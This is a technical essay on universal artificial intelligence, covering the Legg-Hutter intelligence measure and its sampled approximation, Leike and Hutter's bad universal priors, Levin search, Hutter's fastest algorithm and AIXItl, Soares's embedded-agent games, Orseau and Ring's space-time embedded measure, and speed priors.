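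Sterkenburg (2026) points out in his version of the proof in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds for each individual sequence, not only on average. It limits only the excess loss. Even a predictor that knows a coin is fair loses 1 bit on each flip. The bound also doesn't show when the losses will occur. If a source prints zeros for the first million steps and then begins something complicated, $M$ may incur most of its losses after the millionth step.

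### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

The step from predicting to acting is to use the same weights for scoring agents. Legg and Hutter began with some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, which they condensed into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(f)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu(f).$$

Here $V_\mu(f)$ is the expected total reward of the agent function $f$ in environment $\mu$, and the sum covers every computable environment whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. This is the expected utility $V(f,\mathbf{E})$ from the background section, with total reward as the utility and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ in place of $p(E)$. (The weights add up to less than 1, which doesn't affect the ranking of agents.)

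Under this measure, narrow skill adds little to an agent's score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has given the best reward after each observation. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty, so a very complex environment gets a low weight even if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

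AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this kind of weighted average, but other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Yes wins the note and no loses it, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes. But in the 13th round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. This environment has less weight than the plain version of the game, so AIXI accepts a loss in it to do better in the plain version.

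AIXI's score is an upper bound for bounded agents, because the best agent function that a given machine can produce cannot score higher than the best of all agent functions. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, likewise describes universal agents as an upper bound on general-purpose computable ones. But the bound may be far above what a particular computer can achieve, and the definition of the measure does not specify how far.

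### The Legg-Veness test

No one can compute $\Upsilon$, because it contains the Kolmogorov complexity $K$. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated it by sampling and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated environment programs at random and averaged each agent's reward over them. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being sampled, so the average is already weighted by program length and they did not need to calculate $K$.

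Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance, and threw out programs that never read or never wrote anything. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is flipped, and they ran every program both ways so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

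The table lists the six agents from lowest to highest score in the longest trials, which ran for 100,000 cycles. Most of the agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs.

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | picks any action with equal probability (score 0) |
| Freq | usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | learns the long-run value of each action after each observation |
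| Q(λ) | a more general version of Q(0) that also passes rewards back to earlier steps |
| HLQ(λ) | Q(λ) with a learning rate that adjusts itself |
| MC-AIXI | approximates AIXI, with a world model of limited size and random simulations of the future |

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its larger model takes longer to learn. When they gave MC-AIXI more simulations per decision, its score rose consistently. When they let it use more of its history, the improvement seemed to level off at a depth of eight. The ranking also stayed the same after small changes to the language, such as a different number of tape symbols or a different order of reward and observation.

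An expected ranking is a modest success, since it shows that the measure isn't absurd when approximated, and Legg and Veness claim little more. A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), closely matched the original results for the four simpler learners but obtained different values for MC-AIXI, the agent that matters most for the link with theory.

AIXI is still used as an upper limit on intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place it at the far end of a scale that passes through human-level AI and systems that outperform large organisations of experts. They note that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, even with the same training data, and that AIXI is guaranteed to come out ahead only as the set of tasks widens towards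 all computable ones. They also say that they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and they compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building an engine.

### The choice of universal machine

Program length depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. A language built around lists gives short programs, and therefore high weights, to environments that involve lists, and a language built around logical rules does the same for environments with rules. This is tolerable for prediction because switching machines adds at most the length of the translating program to the total loss. That length may be large, but it is added only once.

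Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents are not protected from a bad choice of universal prior. Hutter invented AIXI, yet he and Leike describe their results as "entirely negative". They construct two priors that meet every formal condition for universality but ruin AIXI's behaviour.

The indifference prior is for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1.

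1. Start with an ordinary universal machine, and build a new one whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits.
2. The new machine runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine, but scrambles the agent's actions on the way. If the $k$-th extra bit is 1, it swaps the agent's $k$-th action for the other one.
3. The extra bits are coin flips. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive either action at each step.
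4. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to the probability of any reward, and all ways of behaving are equally good.

Experience doesn't help the agent, because each step has its own extra bit, and working out that the machine swapped the last action gives no information about the next one. The new machine is still universal, since a program that begins with $m$ zeros leaves the actions unchanged. But it is peculiar, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and someone has to redesign it if the agent's lifetime grows.

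The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Take any computable way of behaving, such as always going left.

1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent goes left. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever.
2. Mix this environment with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is still universal. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the threatening environment has about 99 per cent of the total.
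3. While the agent goes left, both parts of the prior make identical predictions. No observation can shift the ratio between them.
4. Put values on a scale from 0 to 1. Going right is then worth at most about 0.0099, because the agent is 99 per cent sure that it leads to nothing.
5. Going left is worth whatever the ordinary mixture expects from it. As long as that is more than 0.01, AIXI goes left.

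If going left always gives a reward of 0.1 and going right would give 1, AIXI can still go left forever if it expects to be punished for going right. Going right once would correct this belief, but the belief keeps AIXI from trying. Extra exploration can fix this, though it has a drawback that a later section discusses. Leike and Hutter also describe a case in which AIXI is rewarded for predicting bits but holds a dogmatic belief that leads it to predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

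The same change hardly affects a predictor. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic prior gives every sequence at least 1/200 of the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it, so the extra log loss is less than 8 bits in total. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guesses, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions and may not get a second chance.

### Optimal for some machine

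These constructions undermine the Legg-Hutter score as an absolute measure. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built on another. A fixed AIXI also scores close to the minimum if the measure puts, say, 99 per cent of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 for ever and any other first action leads to reward 1 for ever. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Choosing a suitable universal machine can therefore bring any program arbitrarily close to bounded-optimal.

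Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property defined without weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In his thesis, Legg counted this among the strongest results known for a completely general agent, but Leike and Hutter show that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

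The proof takes an arbitrary agent, say one that always goes left, and assumes that a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two must act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent goes left and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable, and therefore in the class, even when the agent is not computable.

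The claim that AIXI is the best agent therefore depends on a weighted average over environments, and the weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

Insisting on a reasonable machine doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior if the only requirement is short translating programs, which Legg and Hutter remark exist between reasonable machines. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run any ordinary program. The translator in the other direction has to describe the dogma, but that description is short if the dogma is to go left. "Short" is also relative to some machine that everyone already accepts as ordinary. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid relying on such a machine by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found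 that none exists.

Legg and Veness offer evidence rather than proof. They chose a simple existing language and got a sensible ranking, though they concede that this is only one data point. They also suggest that a machine designed to resemble the real world would produce more realistic weights but be much harder to build. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and propose training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That seems sensible, but it replaces a weighting derived from first principles with one that depends on which data someone collected.

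### Sterkenburg's objection to "universal"

Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, questions whether the prior is universal even for prediction. His argument, in a preliminary book chapter dated March 2026, begins with two requirements that Hilary Putnam used in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. A universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should be computable, or else it is hardly a method. No predictor can meet both requirements because, as the background section explained, a program can run any computable predictor and always write the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability.

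Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, widens the class from computable probability distributions to lower semicomputable semimeasures. Unlike the narrower class, this one contains a mixture, $M$, that dominates all its members. But a predictor needs conditional probabilities, and those of $M$ are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg proves this by contradiction. If they were, a program could write a run of 1s while approximating, from below, the probability that another 1 comes next. Once it found a point where this probability exceeds one half, it would write a 0 there and begin a new run. It would always find such a point, because $M$ learns any endless run of 1s. The program would therefore produce a computable sequence in which $M$ gives the actual next bit a probability below one half infinitely often, which contradicts the prediction bound.

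One could widen the class again, to all limit-computable predictors, but the original argument still works with a halting oracle. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every further level.

A program can approximate $M$'s predictions, but this doesn't help much because a forecaster has to stop approximating at some point and give a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecaster is a computable predictor and no longer universal. Without such a rule, nobody can carry out the method.

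Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. The prediction bound follows from dominance, which only requires that every hypothesis has some weight. Solomonoff's priors have several mathematically equivalent definitions, and in some of them short programs have no special role. He also points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the ideal for some choice of universal machine, so advising practical methods to approximate the ideal only amounts to advising them to include many hypotheses. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a given method makes and where they hold.

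Legg and Hutter had already answered part of this with a comparison to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no test can check for every regularity. A definition tied to a fixed set of tests would be worse, since someone could construct a sequence that passes them all and still follows a pattern. They think a definition should capture the concept, even if practical tests fall short of it. Genewein and colleagues defend the restriction to computable environments by citing the widely held conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process with finite resources. Sterkenburg regards this as an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

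Most of his critique concerns a predictor that runs $M$, so it applies less to bounded optimality, where the prior is part of the standard a designer uses to judge programs and no program has to compute it. A standard can be incomputable and still be well defined, and the Legg-Veness test shows that one can estimate scores by sampling. The choice of universal machine is still a problem, as is the question of why its weights are better than others. A claim that a program is bounded-optimal under the universal prior has to name both the machine that runs the agent and the machine that measures the length of the environments. The claim is informative if that length is measured in a simple, familiar language, but it still isn't neutral.

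### Length without time

Sampling also showed that an environment's weight depends on the length of its program, not on how long the program runs. For bounded agents, this is the prior's most important feature. Two 30-bit environments have equal weight even if one responds at once and the other computes for $10^{50}$ steps before each response.

This makes no difference to AIXI, which has unlimited computation. On a real machine, the hypothesis that would limit the total loss to 100 bits may take longer to run than the whole sequence takes to arrive. The bound still holds for $M$, but every program on that machine may lose far more than 100 bits.

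Legg and Veness allowed each environment 1,000 steps of computation per cycle and discarded any program that went over, which left about 90 per cent of the programs. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on their results. But they were no longer sampling from the universal prior, because a program's chance of inclusion now depended on its speed as well as its length. Other priors give slower programs less weight. The universal prior ignores running time, so a short environment that no machine could simulate in time keeps its full weight in the score of every bounded program.

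## The best bounded program under the universal prior

The universal prior supplies what bounded optimality lacks for a general-purpose agent, a definite list of environments with definite weights. Fix a computation budget of $t$ steps per action and $l$ bits, and let $\Pi_{t,l}$ be the set of programs that keep within it. The best of them is

$$p_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_{p\in\Pi_{t,l}}\ \sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu(p),$$

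where $V_\mu(p)$ is the expected total reward that $p$ earns in environment $\mu$, delays included. The sum is the Legg-Hutter measure, and the restriction to $\Pi_{t,l}$ comes from bounded optimality.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring called this combination straightforward and wrote out a version. In their version, the $l$ bits must hold both the program's code and its working memory, and a program that hasn't finished after $t$ steps gives a default action. A program may also output its own replacement along with each action, as long as the replacement stays within the same limits.

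### Three programs and three environments

To see how the budget affects the result, suppose there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and three programs. A program that exceeds the budget answers too late and earns 0 in every environment.

| Program | Steps per action | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Score if on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
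| B | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| C | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.831 |

A is the best program with fewer than 10 steps per action, B with 10 to 99, and C with 100 or more. C scores nothing at 99 steps, but with at least 100 it scores 0.05 less than A in the simplest environment and 0.45 more in each of the others.

The choice of universal machine can matter more than the budget. Suppose another machine needs three more bits to describe the second and third environments, so that their weights fall to 1/32 and 1/64. A then scores 0.523, B about 0.513 and C about 0.520, so A is the best program at every budget.

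### Why a best program exists and why it is hard to find

A best program exists because, as with the chess computer, there are finitely many candidates, here at most $2^{l+1}-1$. For any particular budget, there is a trivial program that prints the answer, because the answer is a finite string. The difficulty is finding a single procedure that works for every budget.

A procedure for finding the best bounded program would have to compare infinite sums over environment programs. It could approximate these sums from below, as one approximates the universal prior itself, but at any moment some environment programs have not yet produced any output. Suppose that these programs have a combined weight of 0.1 and that the leading candidate is ahead by 0.05. They could reverse the order only if they eventually produce output, and no general test can determine whether they will, since such a test would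 solve the halting problem.

If exactly one candidate is best, it will eventually rank first and stay there, but a tie causes the same problem here as it does for AIXI. Orseau and Ring note that although their definition is incomputable, the program it picks out is an ordinary one that the machine can run.

### Legg's limit on simple predictors

No short program can learn to cope with every simple environment, so writing one is not a way to avoid the search. Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that this is true even for prediction. His predictors see the bits of a computable sequence one at a time and guess the next. They have unlimited time and data, and a predictor counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

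A program can run any predictor $p$ and always write the opposite of its prediction, as in the proof that the universal prior is incomputable. The predictor is then wrong about every bit of the sequence. The program that generates the sequence consists only of $p$ and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits, this sequence must have complexity above $n$, so $p$ itself must have complexity of at least about $n$.

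Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. Let $h$ be the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that generate infinite sequences. The predictor stores $h$ and runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until $h$ of them have produced enough output. It then predicts with one that agrees with the data so far. After some point, only the $h$ programs that never stop producing output can produce enough, so the predictor always finds $h$ programs and uses one that will not stop. Storing $h$ takes about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 318 bits for $n=300$, and the rest of the code adds a constant.

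Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in zeros, no matter how complicated the beginning is. But no short program can learn *all* sequences up to a high level of complexity. Legg points out that extra time doesn't help, and that the result still holds if complexity includes running time, because reversing a guess takes almost no time.

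The result is less informative about average scores. The sequence that defeats a 300-bit predictor may have a weight of only about $2^{-300}$, so failing on it barely lowers the predictor's average score. A bounded program may lose far more on environments whose programs are short but take too long to simulate.

### Levin search

In 1973 Levin described a search that divides time among programs much as Solomonoff's prior divides probability. It applies to inversion problems, where the task is to find a $y$ with $g(y)=x$ and $g$ is quick to compute. In factoring, for example, multiplying two numbers and checking the product is easy, but recovering the numbers from the product is much harder.

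Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program $p$ a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the time. Whenever a program prints a candidate, the search applies $g$ to it and stops if the result is $x$. If $p$ needs $T$ steps to find an answer, including the time to check it, the whole search takes at most $2^{\ell(p)}\,T$ steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this bound is about a billion steps.

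In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ shorter than $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2.

The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, which is usually large. The method also depends on checking each program's output, since it has no other way to tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent has no quick way to check that an action, such as going left, has the highest expected reward over all computable environments, and Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that Levin search can't handle.

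### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the check with a proof. It starts with a correct but possibly very slow program for the problem and searches for faster programs that provably give the same answers, using three processes that share the machine's computing time.

- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When a proof shows that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a time bound $t_p$, the process adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
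- Another 10 per cent goes to computing the listed time bounds for the actual input $x$. Shorter entries get more of this time. The process keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running that program, for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on. Each run starts afresh with whichever program has the lowest bound at that moment. As soon as a run finishes, the algorithm prints the answer and stops.

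For every program $p$ with a suitable proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the bound itself. The 5 has a simple origin. Repeated doubling costs a factor of at most 4, just as it did for unknown deadlines, and the doubling runs get only 80 per cent of the machine.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two $n\times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a known but more complicated one takes $c\,n^{2.81}$ for a large constant $c$. Nobody knew whether a method with $d\,n^2\log n$ steps existed. If some method provably multiplies the matrices in that many steps, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about $5d\,n^2\log n$ steps plus a constant, even if nobody has discovered the method.

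The constant makes this useless in practice, as Hutter more or less concedes. It contains the factor $40\cdot 2^{\ell+1}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the proof in bits. Even a 1,000-bit proof, which would fit into 125 characters of text, gives a constant of more than $10^{302}$ steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a bound of order $\ell^2\,t_p(x)$ for a simpler algorithm. This is hard to believe unless the bound leaves out the search time, because checking one proof takes about $\ell^2$ steps and a blind search has to go through around $2^\ell$ candidates.

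Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because every program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. Requiring proofs also keeps this result from applying to Hutter's algorithm, which ignores any program whose correctness and speed it can't prove.

### AIXItl

Hutter had already used proofs in a similar way to construct a computable agent, AIXItl, named after its limits on time and length. He rejects the obvious approach of keeping AIXI's formula and including only environment programs with at most $l$ bits that respond within $t$ steps, because the resulting agent only beats other brute-force planners. In chess, it would be better than any exhaustive search that takes $t$ steps, but such a search plays very badly.

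AIXItl instead selects among whole agent programs. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it would earn from then on, and AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. A worthless program could be selected by overestimating its reward, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under the universal prior, whatever the history.

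1. Write out every string of $\ell_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof of this kind. Keep the programs that have one.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Stop any program that takes more than $t$ steps in a cycle, and count its claim as 0.
4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.
6. Pass the new observation and reward to all the programs and return to step 4.

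Hutter calls this a "best vote", though it works more like an auction. Suppose three programs remain. One recommends left and claims a value of 0.6, and another recommends right and claims 0.7. The third recommends waiting, which would earn 0.9, but it claims only 0.5 because it can't justify a higher value in the time available. AIXItl goes right because that recommendation comes with the highest claim.

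Programs with provable claims exist. A program can approximate its expected reward from below, stop after a while and claim the total so far. The approximation never exceeds the true value, so the claim is easy to prove. With enough time, such claims come arbitrarily close to the highest possible value.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program with at most $l$ bits, at most $t$ steps per cycle and a proof of at most $\ell_P$ bits. AIXItl itself takes time of order $t\cdot 2^l$ per cycle. For $l=300$, which is about 37 characters of text, it has to run about $2\times10^{90}$ programs. A machine that ran $10^{18}$ of them every second would take about $2\times10^{72}$ seconds to choose one action, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Before the first cycle, AIXItl also has to check the proofs, which takes time of order $\ell_P^2\,2^{\ell_P}$.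 This usually takes much longer than a cycle, since a proof about a program tends to be far longer than the program.

AIXItl therefore does not solve the problem posed at the start of this section. It is compared with programs that have a budget of $t$ steps, but it uses about $2^l$ times as many. Asymptotic bounded optimality allows a machine that is faster by a constant factor, but $2^l$ is the enormous constant that Russell and Subramanian wanted to rule out. The theorem also compares only the performance that programs claim, and a program can perform much better than it can prove.

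Hutter doubts that a highly capable program could produce good actions without any justification, but he grants that it might not be able to turn its justification into a numerical bound quickly enough. He also notes that AIXItl may switch programs partway through, so the new program has to continue a plan it didn't begin, which is hard in the same way as taking over another player's chess game. Finally, a program's claims may be sound but have no proof of the required length, or no proof at all. Legg found that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, the mathematical analysis of powerful predictors is similarly limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

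Encrypted messages illustrate the difference between AIXI and any bounded agent. In the RSA system, anyone who can factor a large public number can read the message. A short program can decrypt the message by trying every possible factor, so AIXI needs very little data to learn the decryption rule. A bounded agent with the same data may not have time to find the factors. AIXItl could find them in its set-up phase, but no practical set-up phase would be long enough.

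Genewein and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by computable approximations to AIXI, which suggest that a Legg-Hutter score can keep rising with more computation and data. But they add that brute-force methods need very rapidly growing resources to make only linear gains.

### How incomputable AIXI is

Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI, in some sense, as its limits increase. Leike and Hutter work out how closely any program could approach AIXI's behavior. They first show that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine is chosen.

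Suppose AIXI were computable. Then a computable environment could run AIXI's program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects falls towards 0. But this environment has some fixed weight $w$ in the prior, so deviating is worth at least $w$. Once AIXI expects less than $w$, it should deviate, which is a contradiction because AIXI by definition always acts as AIXI would.

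Accepting slightly worse actions doesn't make AIXI computable either, at least on some universal machines. Leike and Hutter build a prior that gives at least half the weight to an environment where the best action depends on whether a certain program halts. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the interaction eventually ends. An agent that always stays within 1/9 of the best possible value must choose correctly, so its actions reveal which programs halt.

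The table gives upper bounds on how hard each version of AIXI is to compute, measured in halting oracles. Level 0 means computable, and level 1 means limit computable. A level-2 agent needs at most a halting oracle for machines that already have a halting oracle, and so on.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | 1 | 0 |
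| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive value | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original value | 3 | 2 |

The extra level in the last row comes from the original definition of value, which counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and lets it continue forever without further reward, an agent using the original definition chooses the second action. The recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives, so it avoids this mistake and is easier to compute.

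Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. This is a reasonable minimum, but a weak one for bounded agents, because a program whose output eventually settles on the right action may still give the wrong one at the deadline.

### Games that depend on the agent's code

All these results assume that the agent and its environment are separate machines. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AIXItl running inside its environment can do worse than much simpler programs. He described two games to illustrate this.

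In the first, a robot with an item worth \$1 meets a robot with an item worth \$100. The second robot will trade only if it sees a commitment in the first robot's memory. Certain registers must contain code that will hand over the \$1 item on the next turn and do nothing else in the meantime. A short fixed script can put this code in place and complete the trade. AIXItl controls its output but not the memory that contains its own program, and it runs the same program at every step. It therefore never meets the condition, however often it plays.

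In the second game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate. The first player can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative opponent, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which warms up the machine it runs on. The opponent can measure the temperature and refuses to cooperate with a warm machine, in which case both get 1. A simple program that cooperates with little computation gets 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it is always warm and gets 1.

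The games also don't fit the original definition of bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian score a program by the agent function it produces, so two programs that take the same actions at the same times always get the same score. In these games their scores may differ, because the environment responds to a program's code or heat as well as to its actions.

Defenders of AIXItl have replied that the problem is how the robot is wired. If AIXItl outputs a small program, and the robot runs it to the end before restoring AIXItl from a backup, the robot can display whatever code its trading partner wants to see. This refutes the claim that no robot controlled by AIXItl can rewrite its memory. But AIXItl does not take into account that it depends on the backup, so the method works only if the environment does not alter the backup. If the output instead overwrites AIXItl itself, Hutter's theorem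 no longer applies after the first step, and the robot would probably disable itself before it learned what its code does.

Another argument is that AIXI could learn about such situations from experience, since its hypotheses include worlds in which its output stops having any effect and a successor takes over. But these hypotheses would need a lot of weight before AIXI first changes its code, and most of the evidence for them comes afterwards. Hutter describes a similar problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is empty and then stop for good, so it can't learn to recharge by trial and error. He concludes that robots need some built-in ability to survive.

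People would fail these games too, since nobody can rewrite their brain on request or stop it from giving off heat. That doesn't defend AIXItl, because a short script succeeds where it fails. The most accurate defence is that the games don't contradict Hutter's theorem, which is about machines separate from their environment and programs with provable claims. The games do show that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to an agent whose code is part of the environment.

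### Orseau and Ring's embedded measure

Orseau and Ring's main proposal removes the separation altogether. In their space-time embedded measure, the environment stores the agent's program, runs it and can change it. The best program is

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p_1\in\Pi_l}V(p_1),\qquad V(p_{1:k-1})=\sum_{p_k}\rho(p_k\mid p_{1:k-1})\big[\gamma_k\,u(p_{1:k})+V(p_{1:k})\big].$$

The designer writes the initial program $p_1$, which is at most $l$ bits long. After that, $p_k$ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at step $k$, and $\rho$ is the probability of those contents given everything that came before. The utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_k$ determine how much each step counts. Actions and observations don't appear separately because both are changes to the shared memory. There is no time limit $t$ because the environment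 determines how much computation the agent gets.

| Standard | Environments | Limits on the program | What runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter measure | all computable ones, weighted by complexity | none | a separate machine |
| Bounded optimality | chosen by the designer | those of the given machine | a separate machine |
| The two combined | universal prior | $t$ steps and $l$ bits | a separate machine |
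| Embedded measure | universal prior or a model of the real world | $l$ bits at the start | the environment |

The older standards are in effect special cases of the embedded measure. If $\rho$ always protects the agent's memory and runs its code for exactly $t$ steps per action, it reduces to the combined measure. Removing the limits then gives the Legg-Hutter measure, and keeping the limits but letting the designer choose the weights gives bounded optimality.

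In the example with three programs, suppose the simplest environment permanently shuts down any program that runs for more than 50 steps. C then earns nothing there, and its score falls from 0.831 to 0.356. B is now the best program, with a score of 0.775, even on a machine that could run C in time. The same formula covers Soares's games, because $\rho$ can depend on the code itself.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 at every step while one pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best program is the starting arrangement that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. It may have to detect and dodge gliders, and it may move away from its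 original cells or grow beyond $l$ bits.

The measure compares initial programs by their results, so the agent doesn't need a special method for reasoning about itself. The best program reasons about itself only to the extent that doing so improves its results. But no program does at least as well as every other program in all environments, even in the long run. For any program, there is an environment that reads its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other program a reward of 1.

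The measure's main weakness is its generality. Orseau and Ring admit that they know very little about the right $\rho$, which has to describe the universe the agent lives in. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think that the measure captures all the problems of an embedded agent, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. This seems fair, since the formula defines the best embedded program but gives a designer almost no help in finding it.

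A less drastic approach is to keep AIXI and change what it assumes about its own actions. AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments but is not lower semicomputable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI may therefore fall outside the ones AIXI considers. Reflective oracles, which a later section covers, are one remedy. Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct one, joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole history and so treats the agent's actions as data to explain, like its observations.

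Wyeth and Hutter try joint AIXI in an environment where the reward always equals the agent's latest action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes confident of this rule. Wyeth and Hutter choose these incomputable sequences adversarially, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by its own choices. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule because it treats actions as inputs and doesn't try to explain them. Solomonoff's rescaling of the probabilities also fixes the problem. It makes joint AIXI's predictions reliable in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, but the proof doesn't cover environments that involve chance.

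## Universal priors that charge for computation time

Suppose two programs both reproduce an agent's data. One is 10 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion. The other is 30 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand. The universal prior gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight. But an agent that can run only a million steps before it has to act can't find out what the shorter program predicts, or even that it fits the data. A prior that penalizes running time as well as length would be more useful to such an agent.

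### Kt complexity and the speed prior

Levin combined the two costs by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the time costs as much as adding one bit, which is also the exchange rate in Levin search. A program prints $x$ in phase $i$ of that search if $\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)$ is at most $i$, so $Kt(x)$, rounded up, is the number of the phase in which $x$ first appears. Unlike $K$, it is computable, because the search can stop there.

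In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the same search into a prior, which he called the speed prior. Phase $i$ has weight $2^{-i}$, and within a phase each program that prints $x$ adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i}2^{-i}\sum_{p\text{ prints }x\text{ in phase }i}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

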